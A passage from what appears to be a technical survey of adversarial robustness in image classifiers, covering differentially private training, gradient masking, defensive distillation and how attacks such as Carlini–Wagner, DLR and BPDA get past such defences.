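| σ = 3, C = 1 | 3 | 26.0 | 40.9 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 13 | 86.9 | 57.2 |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 20 | 98.3 | 65.2 |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 30 | 93.6 | 91.5 |

The custom networks on which PGD stalled were thus the easiest to fool. They were also among the most vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from other networks. Clipping at 10 without noise did no harm on the custom network, so the damage came from the noise. Privacy depends on the ratio of noise to threshold, so the settings σ = 3, C = 1 and σ = 3, C = 10 are equally private, but the Boundary Attack succeeded on 26.0% of digits with the first and 93.6% with the second.

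By a rough calculation, noise with σ = 2 and C = 10 could grow larger than the network's initial weights. Boenisch and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05, batches of 250 and 50 passes through 60,000 images, which makes 12,000 steps. Each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 × 20/250 = 0.004 to every weight. If the gradients didn't correct it, the noise would build up to a standard deviation of about 0.44 by the end of training, whereas the weights in such a network typically start out smaller than 0.1. At C = 1 the figure would be 0.044.

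Measurements of the gradients are consistent with this explanation. Private networks had more gradients of exactly zero than ordinary ones, and on the custom network the share of zeros rose with C. The remaining gradients could be much larger. At the first fully connected layer, they ranged from about −200 to 200 in the private custom networks, compared with −10 to 10 without privacy.

Large weights could plausibly cause both extremes. Units in these networks output zero and pass back no gradient when their input is negative. When a unit is active, large weights can amplify the gradient. Large weights also produce large logits, which can make the computed gradient exactly zero. If the correct label's logit leads the others by 110, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is about e⁻¹¹⁰, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format and becomes zero. The sign of zero is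 zero, so PGD doesn't move, even if there is an adversarial example nearby.

Boenisch and colleagues also deliberately produced three masked networks, with σ = 2 and C between 5 and 7. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 81–95% of digits with changes of size 1. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled these networks on every digit, but it needed changes of 1.34 to 1.82, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network, so the masked networks looked more robust by that measure. An attack with no size limit can therefore reach 100% success and still greatly overestimate the change needed to fool a network.

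In their results, DP-SGD consistently made networks more fragile only when the noise was heavy. Moderate noise had mixed effects. With C = 1, the private custom networks were slightly easier to fool than the ordinary one at size 1 but harder at size 2, where the Boundary Attack succeeded on 71–74% of digits, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary one. The private LeNets at C = 1 were clearly worse at size 1 and slightly better at size 2.

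### The case for robust private training

In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) argued that earlier failures came from poor choices of clipping threshold and learning rate. They began with a linear classifier simple enough to analyse exactly.

The data form two clouds of points, one centred at (μ, …, μ) and the other at (−μ, …, −μ). The positive cloud is K times as spread out as the negative one, with K > 1. The classifier adds a number b, the only value that training adjusts, to the sum of the input values and chooses the positive class if the total is above zero.

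For clean data, the best value of b, b₀, puts the boundary close to the compact negative cloud, because few negative points lie far from its centre. An attacker who can shift every input value by ε can push many negative points across this narrow gap, so the best value against the attacker, b_ε, is lower than b₀ and puts the boundary farther from the negative cloud. Ordinary training moves b towards b₀ because the positive examples are harder and produce larger gradients. If the clipping threshold C is very low, clipping gives every example a gradient of the same length, so the positive examples no longer outweigh the negative ones and b can settle below b₀.

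Bu and Zhang proved that the private classifier has a lower error under attack than the ordinary one if b ends up between b_ε and b₀ and

(K² + 1)/(2K) · ε < |μ − ε| + |μ|

With K = 4 and μ = 1, this inequality requires only that ε be below 0.64. The requirement on b matters more. They argued informally that private training should meet it, assuming a low clipping threshold and no noise, and then ran a simulation with noise in which DP-SGD found roughly the best b against an attack of size 0.075.

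The gain can be very small. With two input values, K = 4, μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for the compact cloud, the paper's formulas show that replacing b₀ with the best b for ε = 0.075 reduces the error under that attack from 0.42% to 0.36% and raises the clean error from 0.19% to 0.21%. The classifier also doesn't become less sensitive to its input, because changing an input value by one unit changes the total by one unit, whatever b is. Private training helps by moving the boundary to where the attacker can push fewer points across. This benefit comes from the clipping, and the noise only makes b vary from one run to the next.

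Their main experiment used SimCLRv2, a network already trained on unlabelled photographs. They kept its layers fixed and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in per cent under 20-step PGD, with a privacy budget of 2 for the private models. "Tuned for robustness" means they chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack at ε = 2/255.

| Training of the final layer | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
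|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, tuned for robustness | 89.69 | 68.85 | 39.63 |
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.29 | 53.56 | 8.14 |
| DP-SGD, tuned for clean accuracy | 92.87 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, tuned for clean accuracy | 94.55 | 15.99 | 0.00 |
| DP-SGD with adversarial training | 90.46 | 75.56 | 53.61 |
| Ordinary with adversarial training | 93.42 | 83.07 | 66.99 |

The private model beat the non-private one by 15 points at ε = 4/255 when tuned for robustness, but lost almost all of its robustness when tuned for clean accuracy. Standard adversarial training was more robust than either private version at both perturbation sizes and kept more clean accuracy.

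All the attacks in the paper use the input gradient. Besides PGD, Bu and Zhang ran FGSM, BIM (an iterative version of FGSM) and APGD (a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size). They didn't try a gradient-free or transfer attack, although a gradient-free attack had exposed the masking in the MNIST networks. FGSM was slightly weaker than PGD, and accuracy kept falling as ε grew, down to 1.20% at 16/255. Both results are reassuring, but they don't rule out masking.

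The scores are also surprisingly high. A network with only its final layer adversarially trained kept 66.99% accuracy at ε = 8/255, while the network of Mądry and colleagues, with every layer adversarially trained, kept 45.8% under 20-step PGD. In a separate comparison, the private model tuned for robustness had exactly 68.85% accuracy under each of BIM, PGD and APGD. Identical accuracies are natural for a linear model but unusual for a deep network. The attacks could have changed the features entering the final layer instead of the pixels, in which case the results would be weak evidence of robustness to changes in the image.

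The paper's other results are more modest. Bu and Zhang trained small networks from scratch on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. With a budget of 2 and ε = 4/255, the private network did worse than the ordinary one on MNIST (95.8% against 97.9%) but better on Fashion-MNIST (69.8% against 64.5%), although its clean accuracy there was about four points lower. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, they trained all the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise smiles. The private and ordinary versions both kept only about 1% accuracy at ε = 2/255, although Bu and Zhang hadn't searched for the most robust settings in this experiment.

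### Why the experiments disagree

*SoK* (2023), a survey of how machine-learning defences affect one another, reports both the masking results and Bu and Zhang's, and calls for more work on when privacy and robustness go together. The question still seems open, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites both sides without deciding between them. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the experiments moved the weights by different distances and with different amounts of noise.

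When the clipping threshold C is low enough to shorten every gradient, the size of the update depends only on the product ηC, so doubling C has the same effect as doubling the learning rate η. Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and raised C from 1 to 10, which made the noise in each update ten times larger. Bu and Zhang changed both. With a privacy budget of 8, their settings tuned for robustness had η = 0.125 and C = 0.25, so ηC was about 0.03. Their settings tuned for clean accuracy had η = 4 and C = 0.1, so ηC was 0.4. Accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 71.1% with the smaller product and 28.1% with the larger one. Bu and Zhang recommend low thresholds with high learning rates, but these figures suggest that the product needs to be small.

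Small updates also help ordinary training. In another comparison on the pretrained network, Bu and Zhang tried eight learning rates for each method and attacked at ε = 2/255. The best private model had a robust accuracy of 81.03% and the best ordinary one 79.57%, a difference of 1.5 points. The learning rate had a much larger effect. Raising it from 1/64 to 1/2 cut the private model's robust accuracy from 81.03% to 26.97%, while its clean accuracy rose from 89.45% to 92.70%. The ordinary model's robust accuracy fell from 79.57% at a rate of 1/16 to 41.75% at a rate of 2. Most of the apparent benefit of private training may therefore come from fitting the final layer less closely to the data. The 15-point advantage at ε = 4/255 is also hard to interpret, because they tuned both models at 2/255 and the ordinary one might have had a better setting for the larger attack.

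Pretraining also matters. If only a final linear layer is trained, the noise affects far fewer weights and can't disturb the layers that turn pixels into features. But those fixed layers still pass changes in the pixels on to the final layer, so their own sensitivity remains. Tursynbek and colleagues had tried a similar setup on CIFAR-10, with fixed convolutional layers from another dataset and three trainable layers on top. Private training still brought the decision boundaries about 11% closer to the images.

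Pretrained features are useful only if they suit the new data. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, pretrained networks on upright images and then trained them privately on rotated ones. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5° and 37% at 67.5°. Experiments that pretrain on ImageNet and then train privately on CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate how well private training works, since the two datasets contain similar objects.

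### Theory and tests beyond gradient attacks

Xu and Chen also analysed the effect of noise mathematically, in a convolutional network with two layers. For an attack under an ℓ∞ limit, they proved that the extra loss is at most a constant times

ε · d · [ T·C/m + √(T·d)·s/m + √d·s₀ ]

where d is the number of values in one patch of the input, T the number of training steps, m the number of neurons for each class, s the standard deviation of the noise added to each averaged gradient, and s₀ that of the initial weights. The terms in brackets limit how large the weights can become. The middle one grows with √T, as expected for accumulating random noise. Larger weights allow the same change in the input to cause a larger change in the output.

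Since this is an upper bound, the actual loss need not rise with noise, even though the guarantee gets worse. On artificial data, the loss under PGD did rise with the noise for some groups of examples. In a test with a privacy budget of 3, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had 58% clean accuracy and 3% under PGD at ε = 4/255. Xu and Chen didn't report an ordinary network's score on the same test, so we can't tell whether privacy made the network fragile.

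Wu and colleagues avoided the problem of masked gradients by measuring certified accuracy. This is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee, at high statistical confidence, that no change up to a stated size can alter the label. They obtained the guarantee by averaging the model's predictions over many noisy copies of each input, which requires no gradients. For changes of ℓ2 size 0.25 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training and 3.3% with DP-SGD. On MNIST, DP-SGD scored higher, with 88.3% against 83.6% for ordinary training. Neither method trained the model to recognise noisy images, which partly explains the very low CIFAR-10 scores.

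Wu and colleagues also measured the input gradient for each MNIST test image. Ordinary training produced a single broad peak of gradient lengths. DP-SGD produced two groups: many images had much smaller gradients than usual, and some had very large ones. They think clipping is responsible. Rare or difficult examples have large weight gradients, which can dominate a batch in ordinary training. Clipping reduces their influence, so the network may never learn these examples properly, leaving the loss steep around similar test images. An average over all images can hide the group with large gradients, although an attacker would find those images easiest to change.

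Adversarial training, the obvious remedy, is difficult to combine with DP-SGD. *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) studies the combination for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. In its upper bound on the training loss, noise added for privacy with variance v contributes a term ηdv, where d is the number of input values. This term doesn't shrink with more training. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST digit, so the same noise makes the term about four times larger.

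Hayes and colleagues then trained convolutional networks and attacked them with 100-step PGD. Adversarial training improved robustness less when training was also private, and the shortfall was larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. They suggest that clipping contributes to this shortfall. In their linear model, a lower clipping threshold leads to smaller weights, which make the adversarial loss more sharply curved as a function of the weights, and they link this curvature to worse accuracy on new data. *DeMem* (2024) also reports that combining differential privacy directly with adversarial training severely reduces both clean and robust accuracy, though it notes that nobody has proved this conflict unavoidable.

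Wu and colleagues had more success adding noise to the training images. They made several noisy copies of each image, averaged the weight gradients from the original and its copies, then clipped the average and added the usual privacy noise. Because each person's data still contributed one clipped gradient, the copies did not weaken the privacy guarantee. With the privacy budget held at 3, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of size 0.25 rose from 3.3% to 41.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. Using adversarial examples instead of random noise raised certified accuracy only to 44.3% and took much more computation.

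## Shrinking, clipping or blocking the input gradient

Attacks are built from the input gradient, so clipping the weight gradient or adding noise to it affects an attacker only indirectly. Clipping the input gradient itself fails because the most common attacks don't use the gradient's size.

### Why clipping the input gradient has no effect

Suppose the input gradient for three pixels is (4, −0.5, 0.002). Clipping its length to 1 gives about (0.99, −0.12, 0.0005), and capping each entry's size at 0.1 gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.002). Both methods multiply each entry by a positive number, so the signs don't change. FGSM uses only the signs, so it still adds ε to the first and third pixels and subtracts it from the second. PGD under an ℓ∞ limit also uses only the signs, so from the same starting point it reaches the same adversarial example.

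Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker usually divides the gradient by its length, which cancels any clipping of the length. Capping each entry separately changes the gradient's direction, but in the example an attacker who follows the capped gradient still gets 79% of the largest possible rise in loss. Some ℓ∞ attacks also use the sizes of the gradient's entries. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) argued that using only signs discards information about which pixels matter most, and found that iterative attacks worked better with coarsely rounded gradients than with signs alone. Capping might weaken such an attack, but the attacker could go back to using signs.

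The defender can't make an attacker clip the gradient. A white-box attacker has the weights and computes the gradient with their own software. Clipping the computed gradient also leaves the loss as steep as before, unlike training with a penalty on large input gradients, which changes the weights.

To stop FGSM or PGD, a defence must make the computed gradient exactly zero or point it in the wrong direction. Some defences have produced zero gradients through the limits of computer arithmetic, and others through operations that have no useful derivative.

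### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of the arithmetic kind is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It relies on a setting called the temperature, T, in the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit for label i, its probability is

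pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Classifiers normally use a temperature of T = 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. With two labels and logits of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 55% and 45% at T = 20.

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to copy the probabilities of a larger one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size:

1. Train a first network on the correct labels, with a high temperature such as T = 100.
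2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network at that temperature, using these probabilities in place of the labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The label for a badly written 7 might give a probability of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1". Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to stop the network from fitting the training data too tightly, which would make it smoother around each image. They also showed that, for fixed logits, raising T reduces the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the input. They argued from intuition and experiments that the benefit remains when T is set back to 1, and acknowledged that this argument needed more formal analysis.

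Distillation looked very effective in experiments. Papernot and colleagues used an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, up to 112 pixel values per image, so that the network gives a chosen wrong label. At temperature T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In a follow-up report, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), distillation also protected against FGSM.

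### How the gradient disappears

The argument about derivatives holds the logits fixed, but training changes them. If a network with two labels gives the correct label a logit 10 higher than the other after ordinary training, the wrong label has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. At T = 100, the softmax divides the logit gap by 100, so the same probability requires a gap of 1,000.

At test time, the temperature returns to 1 but the gap remains 1,000, so the probability of the wrong label is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴. The usual 32-bit format can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability and the gradient both become zero. This can also happen in privately trained networks with large weights.

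The images are no harder to attack after distillation. If a change of ε = 0.1 closes a logit gap of 10 in the ordinary network, and distillation makes every logit 100 times as large, the same change closes the resulting gap of 1,000.

Measurements on real networks agree with this account. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an undistilled MNIST network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much. Papernot and colleagues had found that the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence of lower sensitivity, but they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸.

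### How Carlini and Wagner defeated it

The logit measurements come from Carlini and Wagner (2016), who broke the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They adapted the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, mainly by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the gradient. The adapted attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The distilled network was clearly no safer, though the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network more vulnerable, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

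Their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, which doesn't use the softmax at all. To make the network choose a target label t, the attack looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t , 0 )

where the logits are those of the changed image and c balances the two terms. The second term is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's, and it reaches zero when the target catches up. Its gradient doesn't contain a probability that could round to zero. In the example with two labels, multiplying the logits by 100 makes this gradient 100 times larger.

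Versions of this attack for three norms succeeded on every image tested against networks distilled at T = 100. With a random target label, the average ℓ∞ change needed was 0.18 on MNIST, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary network, and 0.023 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.013. Carlini and Wagner described the benefit as marginal. The CIFAR-10 increase is larger than "marginal" suggests, but 0.023 is still within the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031.

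They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose. With their own attack, the average distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not moved them further away.

Dividing the logits by T should also have made FGSM work, but distillation still defended against it, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. Since FGSM takes only one step, its failure is weak evidence that the network is robust.

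### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

An attacker who doesn't know the right temperature needs a loss that works at any scale. The cross-entropy loss doesn't, as its gradient shows:

∇ₓL = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

The attack is pulled towards each wrong label with a strength equal to that label's probability. If the network classifies the image correctly and the logits are very large, these probabilities all round to zero and the attack stops. If the logits are very small, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and the attack moves towards every wrong label at once, although it only needs to reach one.

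*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, demonstrated the problem with large logits on a network whose input gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD barely worked, but dividing the logits by a constant was enough to get a much more accurate measure of robustness. The paper then proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

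DLR = − (z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and bottom by 100, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. The Carlini–Wagner loss has no denominator, and extreme rescaling could in principle still mask its gradient. Another attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), comes with a proof that rescaling the logits doesn't change the adversarial example it finds.

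Large logits can arise without anyone choosing a high temperature. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) points out that a network can learn to classify its training examples correctly by making its weights larger instead of changing their direction. If the weights keep growing, the gradient vanishes. Sometimes the attacker has to scale the logits up instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 while building the attack, and so got past a form of adversarial training that gives some examples more weight than others.

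In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built on an earlier method that divides all the logits by the gap between the two largest, treats that gap as a constant when differentiating, and then applies cross-entropy. The rescaled gap is always 1, so the gradient can't underflow just because the network is confident. They generalised this to a gap of t and worked out which t minimises the worst-case rounding error relative to the gradient.

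With only two labels, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ). This is small when t is close to zero, because rescaling then shrinks the logits too much, and when t is large, because the wrong label's probability approaches zero. It peaks at about 0.28 when t ≈ 1.28, only slightly above the 0.27 given by the older choice of t = 1. With ten labels and nine equal wrong logits, the best t is about 2.1 by the same calculation, and the gradient there is 43% larger than at t = 1. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues found that attacks were stronger with their loss than with cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss, DLR or the older method.

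Even a gradient of a sensible size can point the wrong way. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) considers attacks that increase a wrong label's logit relative to the correct label's, which they can do by raising the first or lowering the second. At some points these require opposite changes to the input, and the attack follows whichever has the larger gradient, even if the smaller one leads to an adversarial example. Rescaling doesn't help, because it multiplies both gradients by the same number. The paper's attack instead splits the loss into its two parts.

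### High temperatures in recent work

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) tested the temperature setting from defensive distillation on its own. They trained networks on the ordinary labels at various temperatures, then used and attacked them at temperature 1. The table shows percentage accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255.

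| Training temperature | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0.00 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

An accuracy of 94.29% under attack would be 19 points higher than that of the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, even though the defended network had no adversarial training. The figure is far too high, since the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 37.32%. Even 37.32% is doubtful, because that attack evidently missed many adversarial examples. It left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

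Xuan and colleagues argued that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the attacker's gradients at full strength. But a network trained at temperature 100 and used at temperature 1 can have tiny gradients, as a defensively distilled network does. Their other explanation was that high-temperature training places each image about equally far from all the wrong labels, so the cross-entropy gradient has no clear direction. They acknowledged that this gives no protection against an attack that aims for one particular wrong label, as DLR does.

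The effect also occurs in text classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of a film review classifier so that it was almost 100% confident in every answer. Rescaling can't change the predicted labels, but it raised accuracy from 20.1% to 65.6% under an attack that alters individual characters. To get around this, the attacker chose a temperature that gave sensible probabilities on clean reviews, built the adversarial examples at that temperature, and submitted them to the original classifier, whose accuracy fell to 21.6%.

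Training can produce such overconfidence by accident. Raina and colleagues traced one case to gradient normalisation, a technique related to clipping that rescales gradients to a standard size during training. Adding it to ordinary training raised accuracy under the same attack to 59.1%, and correcting the temperature brought accuracy back down to 21.1%.

They found that training with normalisation at a temperature of 200 still helped after the attacker had adjusted the temperature. Accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 21.1% for the same training at temperature 1. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner found that temperature made no difference on MNIST to the distance between the original images and their adversarial versions. High-temperature training may therefore make text classifiers somewhat more robust, although a stronger search through possible edits could narrow the difference.

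### Operations without a useful derivative

A defence can also block the gradient with an operation inside the network. Hard clipping, for example, sets values above a maximum to the maximum and values below a minimum to the minimum, so its derivative is 1 within the range and 0 outside it. Carlini and Wagner had this problem in a version of their attack that clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1 inside the function being minimised. The search could push a pixel well above 1, where the zero derivative left no gradient to bring it back. They solved this by searching over w and writing each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which is smooth and always stays within the range.

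Rounding blocks the gradient almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get past such operations. BPDA replaces the operation with a smooth function only when computing the gradient.

The simplest case is a defence that processes the image with a function g and passes the result to an ordinary classifier f. Such a function usually changes the image very little, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can then pretend that the derivative of g is 1 and use

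∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

This is known as a straight-through estimate, because the gradient passes through g as if g weren't there.

Suppose that g rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1, so a pixel with the value 0.52 reaches the classifier as 0.5. If the loss has a slope of 2 with respect to the rounded value, the true derivative with respect to the pixel is zero, but the straight-through estimate is 2, so PGD increases the pixel. With steps of 0.01, the moves to 0.53 and 0.54 have no effect on the classifier. At 0.551, the limit for ε = 0.031, the pixel rounds to 0.6. A change of 0.031 in the pixel has then changed the classifier's input by 0.1 and raised the loss by about 0.2.

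BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients because individual steps can be wrong. It also depends on keeping the real operation in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was much weaker or failed completely, presumably because it was then searching for adversarial examples against a different network.

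Several defences try to clean up an image before classifying it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that adversarial changes often look like fine-grained noise to people, so removing noise seems a natural remedy. One set of defences included JPEG compression and reducing the number of possible pixel values, and its strongest members kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues bypassed both operations with the straight-through estimate. They reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% using BPDA, together with averaging for the randomised defences in the set.

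The stand-in can also replace computations more complex than rounding. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby, through a computation so long that its gradient vanishes. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at ε = 0.031, which BPDA cut to 9%. BPDA was less successful against Defense-GAN, a similar defence for MNIST, fooling the classifier on 45% of images.

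### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With l levels, entry k is 1 if the value is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to stop networks from responding almost linearly to their inputs, a behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

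*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives two reasons to expect the encoding to work. It may remove small changes, since 0.72 and 0.75 have the same code, and it has no derivative for an attacker to use. But a tiny change can give a value close to a threshold a different code. With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and an attacker with ε = 0.031 can push any value within 0.031 of a threshold across it. If pixel values are evenly spread, that is 56% of them.

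Ordinary PGD can't run on thermometer-encoded values, so the designers built an attack that can. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy under the attack. Adding adversarial training with seven steps of the attack raised accuracy to 80%.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced entry k of the encoding, in the backward pass only, with

min( max( x − k/l , 0 ), 1 )

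This is zero up to the threshold and then rises with a slope of 1. At x = 0.66, the first six entries have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of 0, so the attacker's gradient for the pixel is the sum of the network's derivatives with respect to those six entries.

Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 0% at ε = 0.031 and was already 1% at ε = 0.015, so the encoding had added no measurable robustness.

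With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than their white-box attack had, which was a warning sign. Ordinary adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack, well above the 30% here. Athalye and colleagues think the attack used in training was too weak to find many of the harmful changes, so the network never learned to resist them.

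## Random noise in the running model, and averaging it away

Rounding and similar operations leave an attacker without a usable gradient. A defence can also produce a different gradient every time by drawing fresh random numbers whenever the network runs. It can add this noise to the input, the weights or the activations (the values each layer passes to the next). DP-SGD and the method in *Faults That Fortify* (2026) use noise only in training. The *Faults That Fortify* method runs graphics chips at too low a voltage and uses the resulting hardware errors as noise.

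Fresh noise could help in two ways. Training with noise might make the network's function smoother, which would protect it against any attacker. Noise at run time might also corrupt the gradient that an attacker computes, but this protection is weaker because the attacker can run the network many times and average the noise away.

### Random Self-Ensemble

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) added Gaussian noise to the input of each convolution in an image classifier. Each training step draws new noise and updates the weights using the gradient of the noisy network. At test time, the network processes each image about ten times with different noise, and the resulting probabilities are added up. Each draw of noise gives a slightly different network, so the method works like an ensemble of many networks but stores only one.

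The network has to train with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 20% even without an attack.

To explain why noisy training might make the network smoother, they expanded the loss in powers of the noise. The noise is zero on average, so the first-order term vanishes and

average noisy loss ≈ L + (σ²/2) · (∂²L/∂u₁² + ∂²L/∂u₂² + …)

where the uᵢ are the values that receive noise and σ is its standard deviation. Training on the noisy loss therefore penalises curvature. Liu and colleagues went on to equate this with a penalty on the steepest slope of the loss, but for that step they assumed that the loss is convex, which isn't true of neural networks.

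There is still a link to the slope. In a network with two labels whose logits are made of linear pieces, the sum of second derivatives within one piece is

p(1 − p) · ‖∇(z₁ − z₂)‖₂²

where p is the probability of one label and z₁ and z₂ are the logits. Noise therefore does penalise steep logits, but only weakly for images that the network already classifies with confidence. At p = 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5.

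Under a Carlini–Wagner attack of limited size, the defended CIFAR-10 network kept 86.1% accuracy, compared with 48% for the best earlier defence in the comparison and less than 10% for an undefended network. PGD was a much more effective attack. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) lists the method's accuracy under PGD as 40%, below the 46.1% of a network with ordinary adversarial training, although the two networks had different designs.

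### Parametric Noise Injection

Liu and colleagues set the amount of noise by hand. Rakin and colleagues let training choose it. Their method, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), replaces each value vᵢ in a layer with

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + λ · s · zᵢ

where zᵢ is a standard normal random number, s is the standard deviation of all the values in that layer, and λ is the noise scale. The values can be weights, activations or inputs, but the default is weights, with one λ for each layer. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and λ is 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Training starts with λ = 0.25 and updates it by gradient descent along with the weights.

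Ordinary training reduces the noise scale λ almost to zero, because noise makes the correct label harder to predict. In a small network trained this way on CIFAR-10, λ ended at or below 0.009 in every layer, and accuracy under PGD was 0%. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined PNI with adversarial training, giving equal weight to clean and adversarial images and keeping the noise on while generating the adversarial ones. λ then ended between 0.049 and 0.771 in the first five layers and at or below 0.033 in the others.

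They tested the trained network with the noise on and with it off. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ε = 8/255.

| Network | Clean | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without noise | 83.84 | 39.14 |
| PNI, noise on during the test | 84.89 | 45.94 |
| PNI, noise off during the test | 85.48 | 31.45 |

With the noise off, the PNI network was almost eight points less robust than a network that had never had noise. So training with noise had not produced a smoother function, and the apparent gain depended entirely on noise during the attack. The comparison is a little unfair to PNI, because the network had not trained to run without noise. Larger networks lost less when the noise was off. A 56-layer network kept 41.6% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 40.1% from ordinary adversarial training. A 20-layer network with four times as many channels kept 43.8%, compared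 with 46.1% from ordinary adversarial training.

Rakin and colleagues nevertheless argued that noisy gradients were not the main reason for PNI's success. PNI showed none of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of gradient masking. Its accuracy also stopped falling after about 40 steps of PGD and was still higher than ordinary adversarial training's at 100 steps.

### Expectation over transformation

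An attacker who knows how the defence draws its noise can draw similar noise on their own copy of the network. They don't know which numbers the defender's copy will draw next, so they look for a single change to the input that works for most draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this by maximising the average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

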